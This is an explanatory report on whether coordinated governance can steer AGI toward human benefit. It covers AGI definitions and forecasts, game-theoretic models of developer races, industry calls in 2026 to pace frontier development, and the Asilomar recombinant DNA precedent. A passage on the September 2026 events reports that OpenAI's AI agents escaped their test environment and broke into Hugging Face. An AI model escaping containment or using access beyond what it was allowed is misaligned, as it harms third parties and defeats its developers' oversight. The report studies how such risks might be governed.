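# Can coordinated governance steer AGI toward human benefit? Forums, outside experts and their record

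## What coordinated governance of AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Coordinated governance of AGI is the attempt to guide its development through organised cooperation among AI companies, governments, researchers and others. It includes scientific meetings, expert panels, outside testing of AI models, industry standards and government summits. Supporters expect it to make AGI safer and more widely useful than competition would. Critics doubt that it changes more than companies' public statements.

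The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. In late 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A forum is a standing or repeated meeting at which parties who do not answer to one another discuss AGI and may agree on something. A multi-stakeholder forum brings together companies, governments, researchers and civil society (charities, unions, campaign groups). The Federation of American Scientists, a policy institute, convened such a meeting in the US Capitol in September 2025, as part of a series on AI and global risk. About 80 people attended under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion and lists policy options, which no participant had to endorse.

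An outside expert is a specialist, in AI or another field, who does not work for the developer under discussion. The DeepMind Institute, which opened in September 2026, brings outside experts together with Google and DeepMind staff, as Curi reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (2026). A professor who depends on a company for research money or access to unreleased models still counts as an outside expert, but may hesitate to criticise it.

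### What counts as AGI, and how near it is

Definitions of AGI differ enough to shift its arrival date by years. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure AI against a well-educated adult. They give equal weight to ten cognitive abilities, from mathematics to long-term memory, and a total score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have long since overtaken, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as having all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. He left that post in August 2026 (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human yardsticks entirely, arguing that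 human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

By September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes an earlier claim, a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that language models were already general because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first.

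The unclear definition of AGI is a practical problem for governance, because a promise to stop or to admit inspectors "at AGI" binds nobody if each signatory can decide when AGI has arrived. Participants in the Capitol meeting wanted to base policy on specific capabilities instead, such as the ability to automate much of research and development or to work for long periods without supervision.

Forecasts in late 2026 range from 2027 to mid-century. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. According to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Hassabis said in October that AGI was two to three years off, down from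 three to five earlier in the year. Kanchwala adds that other outlets give different figures for Hassabis's earlier estimate.

The most distant dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2039. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

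Part of the gap comes from the question. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Another part is that forecasters of this kind have lately underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The panel's short-range forecasts fit that pattern. Its median expert thought that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model was measured at 3.1 hours on May 8, before the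 survey closed.

So the early dates deserve more weight than the panel's medians suggest, though the people who give them also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, including Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The spread of dates is awkward for anyone designing an institution, because a body that takes five years to set up would be ready in time if AGI arrives in 2050 but too late to help if it arrives in 2027.

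### Three meanings of benefit

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Hardly anyone objects to that, partly because "benefit" can mean three different things.

Steering AGI toward human benefit can mean three things. The first is avoiding catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, a war started by miscalculation, or AI systems that escape human control. The second is directing AI to useful ends, such as new medicines or clean energy, even where other uses would pay better. The third is sharing the gains among people and among countries, including those with no AI companies.

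Achieving one of these aims doesn't guarantee the others. A developer could take every precaution against disaster and still keep nearly all the profit. The aims also require different instruments. Tests and safeguards inside the company address the risk of catastrophe. What AI is used for depends heavily on who pays for research and who buys the product, while the division of the gains depends largely on taxes, prices and ownership, over which a meeting of AI researchers has little influence. The aims can also conflict. A developer that lets anyone download a model spreads access widely, but cannot then take the model back from someone using it to build a weapon.

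Hassabis's essay touches on all three. He writes about drug discovery, new energy sources and access for everyone, but the standards body he proposes would chiefly test models for dangers, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. He leaves the economic questions to society at large. The DeepMind Institute's agenda includes how to give everyone a stake in AI-driven growth, as Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026), but this does not commit anyone to act.

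Sharing also matters between states. Several speakers at the Capitol meeting warned that early adopters of advanced AI may gain cumulative advantages in research and decision-making, and that rivals who see the gap widen may miscalculate. Experts are also more optimistic than the public. Among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 57.5% think AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years will be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

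### From a meeting to changed conduct

Suppose that a developer's staff discover, while testing a new model, that it gives a novice real help in making a dangerous virus. For cooperation to make a difference, roughly this has to happen:

1. People meet. The developer's staff, their counterparts at rival companies, biologists and officials have to be in contact at all.
2. They come to share an understanding of what "real help" is and how much of it is too much.
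3. The developer discloses what it found, which nobody else may know.
4. Someone whom the developer does not control checks the finding, for instance by repeating the test.
5. Rules follow, in a standard, a contract or a statute, that fix what a developer must do after such a result.
6. Conduct changes. The developer delays the model, adds safeguards or drops it, and bears the cost.
7. The gains reach the public: say, a safe version that speeds up vaccine research in countries that could never have built one.

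A failure at any of these points can leave conduct unchanged. The one company that matters may not attend the meeting. Participants may use the same terms but mean different things by them, as happens with "AGI". Lawyers may forbid disclosure to protect trade secrets or for fear of competition law, which restricts agreements between rival firms. An evaluator may see only what the developer chooses to show, or a rule may carry no penalty. Even if a company does hold its model back, the danger remains if a competitor releases a similar one the next week.

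If each of the seven steps had a four-in-five chance of success, independent of the others, all seven would succeed about one time in five. In practice, the steps are not independent, because people who have come to trust one another disclose more. The steps also do not always happen in this order. A statute can force a company to disclose information even if it shares no understanding with anyone, and an engineer persuaded by a good argument may change a test without a rule requiring it.

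The early steps also take the least effort and are the easiest to see. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* is a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI safety institute. Between October 2025 and July 2026 it published five papers, on subjects such as control of AI agents and international collaboration. These papers contribute to a shared understanding, but evidence that they led any developer to act differently would be much harder to collect.

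### Whether cooperation is enough

Some people think developers can largely govern AGI themselves, because they know their models better than any ministry does, they can rewrite a test in weeks, and a disaster at one company would damage all of them. Hassabis has said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Kanchwala quotes this alongside Hassabis's warning of a serious security incident within about two years. But under Hassabis's proposal, companies would submit their models for testing voluntarily only at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, companies would have to pass them to sell their models in the United States.

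Others hold that only binding law will work. They argue that developers keep voluntary promises only until doing so becomes expensive, and that the most reckless developers are the least likely to make them, so careful developers lose ground to careless ones. A law applies to both, but only within the country that passes it, and legislators can lock in the wrong test for years. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align an AI able to replace their researchers. Their proposal combines the two approaches, ideally with an industry-wide pause now and then an international agreement.

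A more suspicious view is that forums mainly serve the companies. On this view, attending makes a firm look responsible, lets it influence the terms people use, and provides a reason to delay legislation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, complained in 2019 that industry representatives had pressed to remove the phrase "red lines" from the group's ethics guidelines, and he called the outcome "ethics washing". The suspicion is reasonable, but a forum may still do some good when companies join for selfish reasons, because a company that wants a reputation for caution may have to act cautiously to keep it.

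The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if AGI could prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. But a year's delay would save eight million lives on average if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe fatal to all eight billion people by a tenth of a percentage point. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how much it would reduce that risk, which depends on what people do with the year.

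### Timeline, 2015–2026

- January 2015: AI researchers meet in Puerto Rico and back an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial.
- December 2015: OpenAI starts as a non-profit that promises to benefit humanity.
- September 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft found the Partnership on AI.
- January 2017: A conference at Asilomar, California, produces 23 principles for AI.
- May 2019: The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopts principles on AI.
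- March 2023: An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments, promises that no law enforces, at the White House.
- July 2023: Four developers found the Frontier Model Forum to work together on safety.
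- November 2023: 28 countries and the European Union sign a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park, England.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise, at a summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- January 2025: A panel under Bengio publishes the first full International AI Safety Report.
- February 2025: The United States and Britain decline to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.
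- August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue among governments.
- September 2025: The Federation of American Scientists holds its AGI meeting in the US Capitol.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- July 2026: Hassabis proposes a US standards body for frontier AI.
- September 2026: Google and DeepMind open the DeepMind Institute.
- November 2026: Forecasters at the AI Futures Project call for an industry-wide pause.

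## Why rival developers race, and when talking can change it

A developer that holds back a risky model bears the cost of the delay and may lose customers to a competitor that presses on. Companies can therefore end up racing even when they would all rather be careful. Whether a meeting or a joint statement can stop them depends largely on how much a company gains by racing while the others hold back.

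### A game for two companies

Suppose companies A and B are each about to train a more powerful model. Each can either race or be careful, testing at length and delaying if the tests go badly. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. In each pair of numbers, the first is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B, taking into account profit, reputation and the risk of disaster.

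| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the chance, as A sees it, that B will be careful. Being careful then gives A an average of 4p, since A gets 4 if B is careful and nothing if B races. Racing gives A an average of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Being careful is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. Below that, A races, although it would much prefer that both were careful.

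This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to be careful if it expects the others to be careful too. Talk can raise A's confidence that B will be careful, provided A believes what it hears. If that confidence rises from 50% to 70%, A switches from racing to being careful, even without a change in the law or the threat of a fine.

The result changes if the lone racer's payoff is 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to build an AI that improves itself could take most of the market. Racing then gives A 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Care would match that only if p were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability, so A races even when it is certain that B will be careful. B reasons in the same way, and they get 2 each when they could have had 4, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Talk alone fails here because A gains by breaking its promise even if it fully believes B's.

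A penalty for racing can fix this. Let k be the expected penalty, meaning the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. Racing then gives A 2 + 3p − k, so A does at least as well by being careful when k ≥ 2 − p. Trust halves the penalty needed, from 2 if A is certain that B will race to 1 if A is certain that B will be careful. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine needed falls from 4 to 2. A penalty in between, say k = 1.5, turns the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game, in which care is at least as good for A as racing once p reaches 1/2, and talk matters again. The standards body that Hassabis proposes could impose such a penalty by keeping untested models off the market.

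### Why a promise may not be believed

Even in the first version of the game, a company's promise to be careful is weak evidence that it will be. A company that plans to race gets 3 if its rival is careful and only 2 if its rival races too, so it has a reason to promise care even though it plans to race. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. A promise is more convincing when making it requires the company to give something up, or when someone else can check it.

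Each company also has to guess what the other believes about it. Suppose that A and B both want to be careful, but A suspects that B expects A to race. A will then expect B to race in self-defence, and will race as well. To avoid this, they need common knowledge of their good intentions, meaning that each knows the other wants to be careful, knows that the other knows this about it, and so on. A public declaration or a meeting creates common knowledge better than a series of private letters, because everyone present sees everyone else hear the same thing.

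In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, made common knowledge part of a wider argument for cooperation among AI companies. They asked why drug companies, which also gain by being first, do not race to the bottom on safety, and thought the most likely answer was that regulation, lawsuits and customers make failure expensive. These pressures are weaker for AI. Buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would exceed what any company or insurer could pay. AI companies would therefore have to supply some of the missing restraint themselves, while still competing on everything except the level of safety. This would be in their interest if racing leaves them all worse off.

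Askell and colleagues list five things that make such cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the others are changes to the four outcomes in the table: a bigger gain when all are careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that races alone, and a worse result when everybody races. If a careful company that falls behind still gets 1 instead of 0, the confidence that A needs drops from 2/3 to 1/2. OpenAI tried something like this in its 2018 charter, when it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The confidence needed also drops to 1/2 if new evidence persuades the companies that mutual racing is worth only 1 to each. Outside experts can therefore matter even without power over anyone, because a convincing test result can change how a company rates the outcomes.

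Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, and a company that expects to need its rivals' cooperation next year has a reason not to cheat this year. Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. But Askell and colleagues concede that companies can be more or less careful, and that they may honestly disagree about whether someone has broken a vague agreement. Their argument also assumes that being first is worth a lot, which is not true in many industries.

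### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, which predates most of today's developers. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

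Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, talent and resources matter more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They do so for teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

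| Teams, enmity, µ | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity usually make disaster more likely and, more surprisingly, so does more knowledge of rivals' capabilities. Suppose everybody knows that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, and the leader's safety level is s. To overtake, the runner-up must accept a safety level of s − Δ, which is also what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up stops trying to overtake when the two values are equal, at s = Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.2, the leader ends up with a one-in-five chance of avoiding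 disaster. Teams that do not know how close the race is have less reason to cut safety that far. Still, the last row of the table shows that if capability counts for little and enmity is moderate, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

On this account, a forum at which companies compare their progress could do harm, because the dangerous knowledge is about capability. But in the two-company game, A needed a different kind of knowledge, about how B would behave. Armstrong and colleagues themselves recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to study a promise by companies to share extraordinary profits. If the losers of the race receive part of the winnings, a rival's success hurts them less, which reduces enmity. Halving the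 enmity in the first row of the table cuts the risk from 42% to 23% for teams that know everything, so an agreement about who benefits might also make development safer.

The model leaves out a lot. Its teams choose once and cannot react to one another, they race to a single finish line with one winner, they cannot make binding agreements, and a disaster harms every team equally.

### Races in which companies can respond

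Later models change these assumptions and produce different results. In *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the race runs over many rounds, and in each round a developer can follow safety precautions or skip them to go faster. Only developers that skip precautions can lose their gains in a disaster, which becomes more likely the more often they skip them. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to take precautions, because it can avoid the loss by doing so.

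*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the opposite assumption, that a catastrophe hits everyone alike. Each player then expects the same loss whether it waits or goes ahead, so the loss cancels out and even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. Similarly, subtracting 100 from every number in the two-company table changes neither company's best choice. But the loss cancels only if A's own choice leaves the chance of disaster unchanged. In the version where racing alone has a payoff of 5, if A's racing adds enough risk to lower its own payoff by more than 1, A does better with care, which gives it 4, and the game becomes an assurance game again. Much therefore depends on whether the head of a company thinks that restraint makes a disaster less likely, or that somebody else will cause it anyway.

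Real developers can also watch one another and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this at any moment, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If that risk is low, they race. If it is high, mutual racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down temporarily, even against a rival that never does. In the middle range, both racing and "pacing" (advancing no faster than safety research) are stable, as in the assurance game.

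In one of their examples from the middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race. If the two firms start level with safety research and both pace, the same formula gives each of them 0.40.

Pacing also requires each firm to notice when the other speeds up. In a variant of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product. If safety research moves at half of full speed, a firm that cheats unnoticed for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and keeps it after its rival finds out. In the middle range, pacing holds only if firms detect cheating soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could speed up detection.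 So knowledge of a rival's progress can reduce the danger among firms that can respond, even though it raised the danger among teams that could choose only once. A forum that shares such information would do best to share it early and regularly.

If capabilities are already far ahead of safety research, the leader in this model keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost it too much. The model has only two firms, though, and both care only about profit. Firms that also cared about harm to others would find pacing easier to sustain.

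### Which game the developers are in

Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed the problem on stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Hassabis said a somewhat slower pace than he expected would be better for society. Amodei would also have liked more time, but argued that rival states were building the same technology at a similar speed and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work something out. Asked in a Bloomberg interview at Davos whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined, Hassabis said he thought so.

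If both men meant what they said, they were in an assurance game with each other. Amodei thought the game with China was harder.

By September the subject was urgent. Over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no company had solved monitoring or alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow development. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that the companies were gambling with people's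 lives.

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* how the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slowdown within nine hours on Saturday, September 12. Amodei began at 10 a.m. with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote that "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of earlier calls of this kind. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chairman, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

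Amodei's essay was the only detailed plan of the four. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists its three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the most feasible international agreement was a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought joint testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, would be the hardest.

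Several commentators, including Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026), called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. Connor Martin also used the term when interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, but he described an assurance game. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, such an assurance would not help, because each company would race anyway.

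His other evidence is less encouraging. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the September statements. A large reward for whoever keeps going raises the lone racer's payoff from 3 towards 5, and recursive self-improvement would raise it further, because a small lead could grow quickly. The preferences stated on September 12 by the heads of a few American companies fit an assurance game, but holding back in this one takes a lot of confidence that the others will also hold back, and it may not stay an assurance game for long.

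Coordination gets harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose a developer benefits from being careful only if the chance that all its rivals are careful is at least 2/3. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all of them are is 73% with three rivals and 66% with four, just below the threshold. Some developers are well below 90% likely to be careful. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, meaning an agreement among several developers or states to advance AI more slowly than each would alone. Berkowitz saw no comparable change of mind in China, where outsiders would also find it harder to verify that a developer had kept to an agreement.

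### After September 12

The statements did create a kind of common knowledge. Each company head now knew that the others had publicly favoured slowing down, and that they knew the same of him. But they had not agreed on what slowing down meant. In an interview the day before, Altman said he expected the four to produce a joint plan, but Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, noted that nobody had explained whether work would stop or slow, or who would monitor it. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on measuring progress but not on the limit, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026).

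The clearest action so far concerns outside evaluators. In the September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them lasting access close to an employee's, whatever other companies did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced in October that it had admitted six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in November. Such access makes hidden racing easier to detect, which raises k and shortens the delay that Fudenberg and Koh worry about, but it does not itself slow AI development.

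ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that an outside group had found Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as in the previous year. That does not quite prove that Anthropic broke a promise. Amodei had written that progress would still seem fast, and Altman said that development should be "slower than it otherwise could be". But nobody outside the companies knows how fast it would otherwise have been, so almost any speed is compatible with such a promise. A usable agreement would need a numerical limit, such as a cap on computing power or on the share of research that AI does by itself.

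Amodei went some way towards that in a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed on December 2 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's essay proposes principles for legislation, including required risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Hassabis's and Musk's posts of September 12 did not commit their companies to anything specific. The DeepMind Institute, which opened in September, does not set the pace of Google's development.

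### Self-serving words and harmful delays

David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, answered the September statements the same night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they did not, Sacks wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, their statements would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when a rule-making body comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to restrain. The fear here is that the leading companies want rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet.

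The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among competitors to do less is often a conspiracy against their customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which companies would love to end by agreement but competition law rightly stops them from doing so. Yet Sacks's test would not show which companies are sincere. In an assurance game, even a company that truly wants to slow down will refuse to do so alone, because it gets 0 if its rival races. The test is better at showing what two companies can do together within the law. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety, while Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and required the government's support.

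The statements also had drawbacks for the companies, which suggests they were not purely empty words. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges unsettled some of the companies' customers. But Congress was under pressure to act and Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a ban on the most advanced AI, so a slowdown on the companies' own terms may have looked like the least damaging option. Concern about safety and a wish to avoid stricter limits could both have motivated them.

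A different objection is that slowing down does harm even when everyone is sincere. Delay postpones cures and other benefits, which is Andreessen's concern. It may also let a less careful country take the lead. Amodei partly accepts this second point. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead.

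It is also disputed whether slower development is safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the danger of using a model of a given capability, which accumulates each month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. A slower developer spends more months at each level and so accumulates more of the first danger, but it also reaches each level with more safety research done, which reduces both dangers from then on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) stresses the benefit to research, arguing that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it.

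If a model in use carries a 0.1% chance of disaster each month, keeping it as the most advanced model for twelve months instead of six adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk. The delay makes the world safer only if the extra research reduces the risk from later models by more than that. At full speed, the developer in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses half of its computing power to make models more capable and 5% for safety. A slowdown that moved computing power from capability to safety would be much more likely to make the world safer than one that left the machines idle or used them to serve customers.

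## How biologists' meetings set limits on research

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop two kinds of experiment, and apparently everyone did. The pause lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, replaced it with safety rules. Those rules are still in force in the United States and have influenced regulation worldwide, as Cobb notes in *Money and murder* (2025). AI researchers chose Asilomar for their own conference in 2017.

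### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who had heard about the plan from one of Berg's students, telephoned to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the later disputes.

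By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made such combinations far easier. When Herbert Boyer described the method at a conference that June, two researchers asked for a discussion of its dangers, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into them. The Academy put Berg in charge of a group, which met for one day in April 1974. In an open letter that July, the group's members and a few colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiments: those that might make bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to other DNA able to copy itself. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

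The letter asked biologists to defer a short list of experiments, which covered a small part of the field, and the deferral had an end in sight. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for a non-profit that works on AI risk, found that the list was short partly so that other scientists would accept it. The letter also created the common knowledge needed in an assurance game, where each party is willing to cooperate if it expects the others to, because every laboratory could see that some of its strongest competitors had signed. A biologist would have gained little by cheating in secret, since scientists earn credit by publishing and nobody could publish a deferred experiment without revealing it. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from work that it never publishes.

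### Four days at Asilomar

Berg drew up the final guest list. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organizers had invited people who were doing or planning the research, and experts on its hazards. A few participants worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric. The reporters agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended.

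Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, argued in an open letter that biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. Participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it. At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people from the agenda.

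Even so, the scientists found it hard to agree. Grace reports that they tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without strict rules. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers alarmed the scientists. Roger Dworkin explained how courts might hold them liable if an organism from their laboratory hurt someone, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up controlling the rules. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Alexander Capron, another lawyer on the panel, recalled their warning that less sympathetic outsiders would step in if the scientists did not take the lead in being careful.

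The organisers wrote a draft statement overnight. The next morning the participants argued over it and voted by show of hands, approving it at lunchtime with four or five against. Watson and Stanley Cohen were among the opponents. Cohen objected to supporting a text without seeing its wording. Fear of outside control seems to have contributed as much to the agreement as any shared view of the danger.

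### Matching precautions to risk

The agreement rested on the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in June 1975, defines four levels:

| Risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
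| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that sprays droplets |
| Moderate | Putting genes of animal viruses, or random pieces of mammal DNA, into bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure to keep air from leaking out, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, bacteria that have passed rigorous tests of their inability to spread |

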